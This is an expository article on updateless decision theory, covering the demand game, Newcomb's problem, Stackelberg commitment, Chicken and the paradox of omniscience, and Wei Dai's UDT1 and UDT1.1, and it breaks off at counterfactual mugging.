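# Updateless decision theory and the cost of out-predicting an opponent

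## The demand game, Newcomb's problem and the terms needed

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and wants. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, holds that an agent should act on the policy that is best by its prior beliefs, without first updating on what it observes. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every input the agent might receive. UDT does well in many problems where others can predict the agent, but badly in some where the agent is the better predictor. The usual example is a small bargaining game.

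In the demand game, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10 without seeing what the other writes. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. For example, players who write 4 and 3 get $4 and $3, while two players who both write 6 get nothing.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes this game played between a human and an agent that follows UDT and can fully simulate the human. The human doesn't know quite how UDT works, but has heard that it predicts very well. The human reasons that if they write 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, since 1 is then the most it can get. So the human writes 9, the agent foresees this and writes 1, and the better predictor gets a ninth of what the human gets.

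Soares and Fallenstein, who wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found the result uncomfortable because it seems wrong that an agent should do worse for being able to predict more. The agent here is the stronger predictor, the player who can work out the other's move by simulation. The human is the weaker player, who cannot do this but knows that the agent can.

### Best responses and equilibria

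By the ordinary standards of game theory, nobody in this story has made a mistake. A player's best response is the move that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The best response to a 9 is 1, because a 0 gets nothing and a 2 or more pushes the sum over 10. The best response to a 1 is 9. For any number n below 10, the best response is 10 − n. Against a 10, every number gets zero, so every number is a best response.

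A Nash equilibrium is a set of moves in which no player can gain by changing their own move while the others keep theirs. Every pair of numbers that sums to exactly 10 is an equilibrium, such as 9 and 1, 7 and 3, or 5 and 5. There are eleven such pairs, counting 9 and 1 separately from 1 and 9. In a twelfth equilibrium, both players write 10 and get nothing, since neither can do any better against a 10.

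Rationality alone doesn't determine which of the eleven equilibria the players reach. Two players can be perfectly rational, in the sense that each plays a best response to the other, and still split the money 9 to 1, because the definition of equilibrium requires neither symmetry nor fairness. Most people would pick 5 and 5 as the sensible outcome. It is the only equilibrium that treats the players alike, and two people who had to play without further information might well choose it for that reason.

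The human's belief about the agent determines the outcome of the puzzle. The human treats the agent's demand as dependent on their own and works out what each possible demand would get them.

| Human writes | Agent's best response | Human gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | any number | $10 or nothing | nothing |

The human can demand at most 9 and still leave the agent a reason to yield. If the human demands 10, the agent gets nothing whatever it writes, so the human could not count on it to write 0.

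This calculation differs from the one in the definition of Nash equilibrium, where each player asks what would happen if they changed their number while the other number stayed the same. The human asks what would happen if they changed their number and the other number changed too, although nothing passes between the players while they write. Philosophers have long disputed whether an agent may reason this way, and Newcomb's problem is the standard test case.

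### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast this choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing, and the agent knows all of this.

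| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two theories of rational choice differ here. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks an action by the outcomes the agent should expect on learning that it will take that action, weighting each outcome by its probability conditional on the action. A correlation between an action and a good outcome therefore counts in the action's favour, whether or not one causes the other.

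Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by what they would cause. When comparing actions, a CDT agent holds fixed the probability of anything its choice cannot influence, such as the contents of a box that the predictor filled yesterday, even if those contents are correlated with its choice.

Let p be the predictor's accuracy, the probability that it correctly foresees the choice, and suppose for simplicity that p is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. The evidential calculation runs:

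- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
- Two-boxing: (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000p

One-boxing and two-boxing have equal expected value when p is 0.5005. Above that, one-boxing has the higher value, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a predictor that is 75% accurate, which makes one-boxing worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. At 95%, the figure in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the values are $950,000 and $51,000.

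For the causal calculation, let q be the agent's probability that the million is already in the box. The choice cannot affect this, so q is the same in both lines:

- One-boxing: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = $1,000,000q
- Two-boxing: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000,000q + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing for any q. The accuracy p may affect how likely the agent thinks it is that the box is full, but it doesn't affect the difference between the options. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning that it is better in every state of the world that the agent cannot influence.

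Defenders of one-boxing point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes two leaves with a thousand. Defenders of two-boxing reply that the one-boxers were lucky that the predictor had put more money in front of them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that people who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but this gives nobody a reason to buy the more expensive ticket. The same book also imagines a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether it was empty or full, and an agent who knows this hardly needs to hear the advice. The dispute remains unsettled after more than fifty years.

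Some causal decision theorists grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a rational person who expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box, because the predictor will respond to that disposition. But they deny that one-boxing itself is rational when the moment comes. So the best policy can prescribe an act that isn't the best one, and much of what follows about UDT depends on whether an agent should choose the best policy or the best act. It also matters when the agent picks the policy. Cooper and colleagues note that if the predictor based its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, an agent who follows CDT and commits at any later date will still commit to two boxes, because it can no longer affect the forecast.

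An exercise in the same textbook shows that an agent can do worse by learning what the other party has done. Before the choice, the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays $100,000. An agent who follows EDT should pay. If it sees the contents, it will take both boxes, because two-boxing then gives it $1,000 more for certain. But the predictor has probably foreseen this, so with 95% accuracy the agent should expect about $51,000 if it refuses to pay. If it pays and then takes one box without knowing the contents, it can expect $850,000.

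The structure of Newcomb's problem also appears in two-player games, which brings it closer to the demand game. Soares and Fallenstein describe a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If the other agent cooperates with probability r, and one's own choice cannot change r, then cooperating is worth 2r and defecting 2r + 1, so an agent who follows CDT defects. But the agents are copies and must make the same choice, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. Cooperating still has the higher evidential value if the copies are imperfect. With an opponent who matches the agent's choice nine times in ten, the values are 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

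The human in the demand game reasons as an evidential decision theorist would, expecting that if they write 9, the agent will have written 1. A human who followed CDT would treat the agent's number as fixed, estimate it, and respond to that estimate. They might write 9 because they were confident that the agent had written 1, but they might equally well write 5 because they expected a 5. CDT gives them no reason to expect a 1 rather than a 5.

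### Two ways to know what someone will do

So far, "predict" has meant two different things. One is simulation, or finding out what an agent does by running its decision procedure. The simulator needs a full description of the procedure and the situation, and enough computing power to carry out every step. It gets an answer, such as "9", but need not understand why the procedure gave it.

The other is reasoning about the agent in general terms. If a person likes money, understands the rules and can see that the other player has written 9, anyone who knows this can conclude that the person will write 1. This takes very little computation and no detailed knowledge of how the person's mind works, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the general premise about the person.

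The predictor in Newcomb's problem might use either method. It could run a copy of the agent and watch what the copy does, or it could learn that the agent follows CDT, work through the short argument for two-boxing, and leave the opaque box empty. The method doesn't affect the payoffs, but it might affect the agent's reasoning. If the predictor runs a simulation, an agent looking at two boxes may wonder whether it is the original or the copy. Suppose it gives each possibility a probability of one half and cares about the money that the original receives. One-boxing gains the original $1,000,000 if the agent is the copy, because it causes the predictor to fill the box, and loses $1,000 if the agent is the original. Cooper and colleagues use this causal reasoning to put the net advantage of one-boxing at $499,500. The argument is weaker if the predictor never ran a simulation, although they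 also consider whether an agent should identify with a mere prediction of itself.

They also show that an imperfect predictor can be a partial simulator. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent and is always right, and on heads it decides at random whether to fill the box and is right half the time, so its overall accuracy is 75%. We therefore can't infer from a predictor's accuracy alone how it makes its forecasts.

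In the demand game, the agent that follows UDT can use both simulation and general reasoning to predict its opponent, while the human can use only general reasoning. The human does not know the agent's procedure in detail and could not carry it out by hand if they did. Also, because the agent simulates the human, a human who tried to simulate the agent step by step would have to simulate the agent's simulation of the human, which would contain another attempt to simulate the agent, and so on. The human can avoid this regress by reasoning directly from "the agent will know my number" to "the agent will play its best response to my number".

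The human is also a perfect predictor here, having expected the agent to write 1, but the two players know different kinds of facts. The human knows a conditional fact, that the agent will write the best reply to whatever number the human writes. This leaves the human's own number open, so the human can compare the possible numbers and choose the most profitable. The agent knows from its simulation that the human writes 9. If the agent treats this as settled, it can only choose between $1 and nothing. Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to a "first mover advantage", though neither player has to move first in time.

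The human's forecast, unlike the agent's, also depends entirely on the opponent predicting well. If the opponent guesses badly or doesn't try to guess, the human has no grounds to expect a demand of 1, and demanding 9 may well leave both players with nothing. The agent can simulate the human regardless of what the human believes about it. But the human's belief in that ability makes a demand of 9 look safe, so the agent would have done better with a reputation for poor prediction.

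This does not yet show that a UDT agent has to write 1. The agent could have reasoned that the human demands 9 only because the human expects it to give way, and that the human would have written 5 if they had known the agent's policy was to write 5 regardless. UDT agents choose by policy, so one might expect them to reason this way. The first question is what UDT does when another party can simulate it, and whether it keeps the advantage it has there when it runs the simulation instead. The second is whether greater predictive power can itself be a handicap, or whether the loss comes from something that only accompanies it here, such as the agent's habit of treating a simulated move as settled. The third is whether the demand game is Newcomb's problem with the human as the chooser and the agent as the predictor, or a different kind of problem.

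## Before 2009: what game theory knew about players who foresee

Game theorists knew long before UDT that a player can lose by knowing what the other will do. The oldest example concerns two firms. Von Stackelberg's *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011), first published in German in 1934, describes a market in which one firm, the leader, moves first and the others follow.

Suppose two firms sell the same good, production costs nothing, and the price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units on sale. If each firm chooses its quantity without seeing the other's, in equilibrium both produce 4 units, the price is $4, and each firm earns $16. Now suppose one firm chooses first and the other sees that quantity before choosing its own. If the leader produces q units, the follower's best response is to produce half of 12 − q, and the leader can work this out. If the leader produces 6,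 the follower produces 3, the price is $3, and the leader earns $18 to the follower's $9.

The follower knows more than before and still has all its options, yet its earnings have dropped from $16 to $9. Once the leader has produced 6 units, the follower earns the most by producing 3. If it produced 4 anyway, the price would fall to $2 and it would earn $8. It could threaten beforehand to produce 4 whatever happened, but the leader has no reason to believe a threat that would cost the follower a dollar to carry out. Game theorists later called equilibria that don't rest on such empty threats "subgame perfect", and the economist Eric Maskin credits von Stackelberg with anticipating the concept by many years.

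Moving second can also be an advantage. When firms compete on price instead of quantity, the follower usually does better than the leader, as *Noisy quantum Stackelberg–Bertrand duopoly game* (2022) notes. Suppose each firm sells 4 units, minus one for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge $4, sell 4 units and earn $16. If one firm moves first, it does best by charging $6, and the follower's best response is to charge $5. The leader then sells 3 units for $18, and the follower sells 5 units for $25. The leader gains the same $2 as in the quantity game, but here it does so by raising its price, which leaves the follower more customers.

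Von Stackelberg's firms may disagree about who leads. If both produce the leader's 6 units, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. In *Endogenous Stackelberg leadership*, van Damme and Hurkens (1999) let each of two firms commit to a quantity early or wait. They found that committing is riskier for the firm with higher costs, and concluded that the low-cost firm will lead.

### Commitment

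The leader gains by making a choice it can't take back. The American economist Thomas Schelling found the same advantage in bargaining and military threats, and built much of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on it. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled having the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. The idea was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A buyer who can prove they have only $200 with them may get a bicycle for that price, even though the seller would have demanded more from someone carrying more money.

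Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Schelling with pointing out that a commitment is useful only if it is irreversible and the rival reliably learns of it. Both conditions are usually hard to meet, because people change their minds and a rival may not believe an announcement or may avoid hearing it.

A player facing an opponent who foresees perfectly does not need to commit to a choice in advance or announce it, because the opponent foresees the final choice, after any changes of mind. So a player who knows that they face such an opponent has a leader's advantage even if both players move at the same moment.

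### Chicken and the paradox of omniscience

Chicken is the standard game for studying this. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff.

| | Other swerves | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Drive on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Brams (2001), in *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis*, uses these numbers only as ranks, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. To take averages, we have to treat them as amounts. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, since either could then get 4 by driving on. In each of the game's two equilibria without randomness, one driver swerves and the other doesn't.

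It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the drivers choose at random. If the other driver swerves with probability q, swerving is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q, and driving on is worth 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q. The two are equal when q is one half, so each driver swerves half the time and has an expected payoff of 2.5.

Suppose that one driver foresees the other's choice and the other knows it. If the ordinary driver swerves, the foreseeing driver will drive on, and the ordinary driver gets 2. If the ordinary driver drives on, the foreseeing driver will swerve to avoid a crash, and the ordinary driver gets 4. So the ordinary driver drives on, and the foreseeing driver gets 2. That is the foreseeing driver's worst equilibrium payoff. It is less than the 2.5 of the mixed equilibrium, and less than the 3 each gets if both swerve.

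The political scientist Steven Brams used the term "paradox of omniscience" for the way a player's omniscience can help an opponent who knows about it. In *Superior Beings* (2007, first published in 1983), he uses game theory to examine how a being with supernatural powers would fare against an ordinary person, with one chapter on Newcomb's problem and the next on Chicken. *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* identifies the paradox in 6 of the 78 distinct games in which two players have two options each and strictly rank the four outcomes. In these six, neither player has an option that is best whatever the other does, and the ordinary player gets their best outcome only because the other player is omniscient and the ordinary player knows it. The paper also identifies two games in which the ordinary player can force an outcome that ranks higher for them than for the omniscient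 player, although both would prefer another outcome.

The demand game, in which the human writes 9 and the agent yields with 1, is close to Chicken. In the forum thread *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which discusses a smaller version with numbers from 0 to 3, one commenter pointed out that a player who gives way in the demand game gets the same amount whatever the other does, while a driver who swerves in Chicken would rather the other swerved too. This difference doesn't affect the paradox, because the foreseeing player would still rather give way than collide.

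Brams also proposed a way out, which he called the theory of moves. The players start from some outcome and take turns deciding whether to switch, until one declines. Suppose both are swerving and the omniscient driver considers switching to get 4. The other driver, left with 2, would then switch too and cause the crash. The omniscient driver would then prefer to swerve, giving the other driver 4 and no reason to move again. This would leave the omniscient driver with 2, so they do better to stay at 3. The same reasoning applies to the other driver, so both swerve.

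This solution works only if the players can withdraw a move, and even back out of a crash. Two governments in a long crisis may be able to, but two people who each write down one number cannot. In *Game theory and omniscience*, Jordan (2023) argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in what Jordan calls normal games, and that other divine properties can also be strategic liabilities. Brams himself had identified six games with a second paradox of omniscience, which he said moves may not resolve.

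### When foresight hurts

In many games, foresight doesn't harm the player who has it. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. One wins a dollar from the other if the sides match and loses a dollar if they don't. Without foresight, both do best to show heads or tails at random, and each expects to break even. A player who foresees which side the other will show wins every time, even if the opponent knows about the foresight, because the opponent loses with either side.

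Foresight doesn't change the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, so a player who foresees the opponent's move will defect whatever it is. The opponent can't influence this reply and so has no reason to cooperate.

The table separates the effect of having foresight from the effect of the opponent knowing about it. The "secret" column gives the foreseeing player's payoff if the opponent plays as they would against an ordinary player. The last column gives the payoff if the opponent knows about the foresight and takes advantage of it. The Prisoner's Dilemma uses the same payoffs as earlier, 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect.

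| Game | No foresight | Secret foresight | Known foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, mixed equilibrium | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Choosing quantities | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| Choosing prices | 16 | 16 | 25 |
| Matching pennies | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Secret foresight never lowers a player's payoff, because the opponent behaves as before and the player can choose a response knowing what the opponent will do. In Chicken, the foreseeing driver gets 4 when the other swerves and 2 when the other drives on, for an average of 3. All the harm comes from the opponent's adjustment, which lowers the foreseeing driver's average payoff from 3 to 2.

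In general, let V(a) be the foreseeing player's payoff from their best response when the opponent plays a. An opponent who knows about the foresight chooses the move a that maximizes their own payoff, given that response. Foresight leaves the foreseeing player worse off if V(a) for this move is lower than the payoff they would have had without it.

Foresight hurts the player who has it only if the opponent gains by choosing a move for the response it will bring, and that move leaves the foreseeing player worse off even after responding well. Driving on in Chicken meets both conditions. A price leader also gains from the follower's response, but the leader's higher price helps the follower. In matching pennies, the opponent has no move that brings a favourable response.

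### Why a player can't simply ignore what they know

Free information never lowers the expected payoff of a person who maximises expected utility and decides alone, because they can always act as they would have without it. Suppose someone can win $6 by guessing whether a card is red or black. Their expected payoff is $3 if they guess blindly and $6 if they look first. In general, the average payoff from choosing the best act in each state is at least as high as the average payoff from any single act.

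This argument can fail when someone else responds to the fact that a player has information. Suppose two people guess the colour of the same card, the second after hearing the first. If they name the same colour, each gets $2, right or wrong. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player should name the other colour, since an even chance of $6 is better than a certain $2. Both therefore expect $3.

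If the first player has secretly looked at the card, they name the true colour, the second player contradicts them, and the first player gets $6. But if the second player knows that the first has looked, they will repeat the first player's answer and both will get $2, so looking has cost the first player a dollar.

Resolving to ignore the card wouldn't help the first player. If the second player believed that resolution and contradicted the guess, the first player could earn $6 by breaking it and naming the true colour. The second player knows this, so they won't believe the resolution. The driver in Chicken has the same difficulty. They want the other driver to think they will drive on regardless, but once they foresee that the other will drive on, swerving is better. A blindfold would help if the other driver saw them put it on, since choosing not to know can be a commitment. Recent work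 on games where a player can pay to simulate the opponent studies when simulating is worthwhile.

Reports that information can hurt predate *Superior Beings*. Brams cites examples from the 1970s, including a 1973 paper by Ho and Blau on "informativeness and competitiveness". Information can hurt, according to *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations*, because competitors are part of a player's environment, and this part may change when the player investigates another part. The proof for a lone decision-maker assumes that investigating the environment doesn't change it. That assumption also fails in the variant of Newcomb's problem where an agent pays not to see the box's contents, because the predictor has already responded to whether the agent will look.

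In 1990, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, studied how an outsider could use this. Their "maven" has information relevant to a game but doesn't play it. They define the inducible set as the outcomes that the maven can make the game's only Nash equilibrium by passing on information. In the card game, an outsider who openly shows the card to the first player lowers each player's expected payoff from $3 to $2.

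Whether information helps or harms players can depend on technical features of a game. *The Value of Public Information in Common-Value Tullock Contests* (Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz, 2015) examines contests in which players spend effort to win a prize. More information makes the players more flexible but less committed. Public information is either never harmful or never beneficial, depending on how a measure of the curvature of the cost of effort changes as effort rises. *The Value of Public Information in a Cournot Duopoly* (2002), by the same economists, gives conditions under which public information has positive or negative value in a market where two firms choose quantities.

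Information is safer in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. *On the Role of Chance Moves and Information in Two-Person Games* (Dreef and Borm, 2003) proves that in zero-sum games where chance first picks the payoffs, knowing the result of the chance move never hurts a player, even if the opponent knows the player has this information. In one example, learning the result raises the first player's expected payoff from 2.5 to about 2.79 if the second player is uninformed, and from about 1.86 to 2.14 if the second player is informed. The opponent's adjustment can't do the damage it does in Chicken, because there is no shared loss, such as a crash, that one player can use to pressure the other.

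### What happens if the follower sees imperfectly

The follower's disadvantage seems to depend on seeing the leader's move accurately. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage. The example is a game with two quantities, S for Stackelberg and C for Augustin Cournot, the economist whose older model has firms choose simultaneously. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives these payoffs, with the leader's first:

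| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

In simultaneous play, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower's best response to C is also C, and both get 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the follower matches it, so the leader plays S and gets 5 while the follower gets 2.

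Now let the follower receive a signal that is right 99% of the time. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that an equilibrium exists in which the leader always plays S. The follower would be certain of this, so they would dismiss a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. But then the leader could switch to C and get 6, so this isn't an equilibrium after all. If the leader always plays C, the follower likewise ignores the signal and plays C, and neither can gain by changing. This is the only equilibrium without randomness, however small the chance of error. Huck and Müller state the general result: when the follower has a single best response to each move, the noisy game has exactly the same pure equilibria as the simultaneous one. ("Pure" means that neither player randomises.)

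Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out mixed equilibria. Bagwell had derived these for the example too, but put the emphasis on the pure one. At 99% accuracy, the game has three equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after signal S | Follower plays S after signal C | Leader expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
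| Pure | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.00 |
| Low commitment | 1% | 51% | 0% | 4.01 |
| High commitment | 99% | 100% | 49% | 4.99 |

In the high-commitment equilibrium, the leader plays C 1% of the time, which is also how often the signal is wrong. A signal of C is therefore equally likely to be true or false, which leaves the follower indifferent between responses. The follower randomizes, punishing a signal of C just often enough to make the leader indifferent between S and C. As the noise shrinks to zero, this equilibrium approaches the outcome when the follower sees the leader's move perfectly. Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists down to a signal accuracy of 75%, where the leader's expected payoff is still 4.5.

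Theorists have disagreed about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two existing theories of equilibrium selection and found that the combination selects the high-commitment equilibrium. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that, unless the payoffs are special, a game with small noise always has an equilibrium close to at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game. But Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, modelled many learning and evolutionary processes, almost all of which allowed the outcome with no first-mover advantage.

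Huck and Müller tested the question on economics undergraduates in Berlin. They assigned 40 students to each of three versions of a similar game, half as leaders and half as followers, and had them play five rounds for money against changing opponents. When the followers' signal of the leader's move was 99% accurate, 13 of the 20 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 90% accuracy, the number rose from 7 to 14. Leaders thus came to rely on their advantage despite the noise. When followers saw the move perfectly, the number of leaders choosing S went from 15 to 17 and back to 14, a decline that Huck and Müller attribute mostly to boredom. The experiment was small, but its results are much closer to van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium than to Bagwell's.

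Bagwell's result helps a foreseeing player less in Chicken than in the quantity game. In the quantity game, the leader's favourite outcome isn't an equilibrium of simultaneous play, so noise can remove it from the pure equilibria. In Chicken, the leader's favourite outcome is already an equilibrium, because a driver should swerve if the other will drive on. It therefore survives any amount of noise, as does the 9 to 1 split in the demand game. But noise also makes the opposite outcome possible. A driver whose foresight is slightly unreliable can drive on regardless of what they foresee, if they are confident enough that the other will swerve. The other's best response is then to swerve.

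## 2009 to 2010: what updateless decision theory does when others can predict it

A player whose opponent predicts them perfectly has a leader's advantage without announcing anything, but only if the player will do what they would have liked to commit to. A driver who would swerve at the last moment gains nothing if the opponent foresees the swerve. UDT is meant to remove this difficulty. An agent that follows it should behave as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make, according to the *Updateless Decision Theory* page on LessWrong, the forum where the theory took shape.

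### How UDT1 chooses

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with source code S. The algorithm receives an input X, a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. To choose Y, it considers what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of something else.

The most direct consequence is that any program that runs S on X as a subroutine will get Y back. Less directly, another program might contain different code that always gives the same output as S, or code that gives only the first bit of S's output. The choice of Y also determines what these programs do, even if the agent has no causal effect on them. Dai calls all of these logical consequences, and treats the physical universe as another program containing S. Since the agent may not know which program its universe is,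 it has a list of candidates, the world-programs P1, P2 and so on, and preferences about how they run.

Dai called the first version simply a new decision theory, and later UDT1. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives it a compact form. For each possible output Y, the agent computes

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

and returns the Y with the highest result. Here E is a list of execution histories, one for each world-program, where a history is a complete record of how that program runs. U(E) is the value the agent places on the programs running in that way. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that they would run that way if S returned Y on input X. The sum covers every possible E, and for any given X and Y the probabilities add up to 1.

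M stands for what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition". The agent needs it because the consequences of S returning Y are mathematical facts, and no agent can work out all of them. Dai had no account of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent has neither proved nor refuted, so he assumed a subroutine that does it, which leaves a large part of UDT1 missing.

In this formula, UDT1 uses the input X only to identify which output it is choosing. It keeps every world-program at its original weight, including those in which the agent would never have received X. An agent that updates would instead use X to rule out some worlds and raise the probability of the rest.

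This usually doesn't make the agent ignore evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, which are drawn one at a time. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes out. After one red ball, a Bayesian updates and answers 4/9, since four of the nine remaining balls are red. UDT1 compares possible answers to the input "red" by their scores across all the orders in which the balls could come out. The orders that begin with white never produce this input, so they add the same amount whatever the answer is. Among the orders that begin with red, the second ball is red in four cases out of nine, so the best answer is again 4/9.

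The two methods agree here because nothing in the worlds that begin with a white ball depends on what the agent says after a red ball. They can disagree if someone in one world responds to what the agent would do in another, as a predictor may.

### Two numbered copies and UDT1.1

UDT1 chooses one output at a time. In February 2010 Dai noticed that this can leave an agent unable to coordinate with copies of itself. Suppose a powerful being called Omega copies the agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

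Copy 1 has to work out what S(1) = A would imply about S(2). If it implies S(2) = A, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = B, and both options look worthless. If it implies S(2) = B, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, and both options look equally good. Either way, copy 1 has no reason to prefer one letter, so it might as well choose A. Copy 2 runs the same code, follows the same argument and also chooses A, so neither gets anything.

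Dai's revision, UDT1.1, puts the input aside and chooses a whole policy first. There are four policies in this problem:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way and settle on, say, A for input 1 and B for input 2. Each copy looks at its own number only after choosing the policy, then gives the output the policy assigns to that number.

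In McAllister's notation, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

for every policy f, where f assigns an output to each possible input. M(f, E) is now the probability that the world-programs would run as E describes if S followed f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest value and, on receiving X, returns f*(X). X no longer appears in the expected utility at all, so the agent can do this calculation once, before it receives anything.

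UDT1 would reach the right answer if its mathematical intuition, M, simply assumed that copy 1 would choose A and copy 2 would choose B, but then whoever wrote M would have done the coordinating. LessWrong gives another case in which UDT1 depends on its starting beliefs. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have answered differently had the coin landed the other way. A UDT1 agent that expects it would have chosen $10 on the other outcome will choose $10 on this one too. UDT1.1 always picks $20 because it compares policies.

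Choosing a policy solves these problems because both copies have the same code and want the same thing. Dai was pessimistic about agents with different code and different preferences. He thought that if logical links can't guarantee a good outcome between two copies of one agent, they may not guarantee one between agents that differ either. The players in the demand game differ in both code and preferences.

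### Newcomb's problem

In the discussion of *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai explained that the world-program for Newcomb's problem calls S twice, once in the predictor's simulation and once when the agent actually chooses. Both calls have the same input, so they return the same output. The agent therefore gets $1,000,000 if S returns "one-box" and $1,000 if S returns "two-box". The agent can't get the $1,001,000 that a two-boxer hopes for, because S would have to return different outputs for the same input.

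The agent reasons the same way about a predictor that doesn't run S, as long as M connects the forecast to S's output. If the forecast is imperfect, the expected payoffs equal those from the evidential calculation.

In the standard problem, UDT1 therefore one-boxes whenever EDT does. The two theories recommend different choices if both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, would take only that box. An agent that sees the million and updates knows what both boxes hold, so evidential and causal reasoning both value taking both boxes at $1,000 more. But the predictor has foreseen this, so such an agent usually finds the large box empty. UDT1 returns "one-box" on the input "I see a million" because the predictor's forecast depends on this output, so an agent using UDT1 usually sees the million.

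The same difference shows up in the exercise where an EDT agent pays $100,000 not to see what is in the opaque box, which leaves it with an expected $850,000. A UDT agent doesn't need to pay, because it can look and still take one box. If the predictor is as accurate about this policy as about any other, the UDT agent can expect about $950,000.

Schwarz disputes that the richer agent has chosen better. He holds that taking both boxes is rational when they are transparent, even though nearly everyone who takes only one leaves with a million. This sharpens the old argument between one-boxers and two-boxers, because the agent can now see exactly what it gives up.

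### Counterfactual mugging

Not updating is hardest to defend philosophically in a problem that Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to the same discussions, posed in *Counterfactual Mugging* (March 2009). Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. The coin comes up tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Omega explains that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent knew nothing of this until after the toss and will never meet Omega again.

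| Policy on tails | Result if heads | Result if tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

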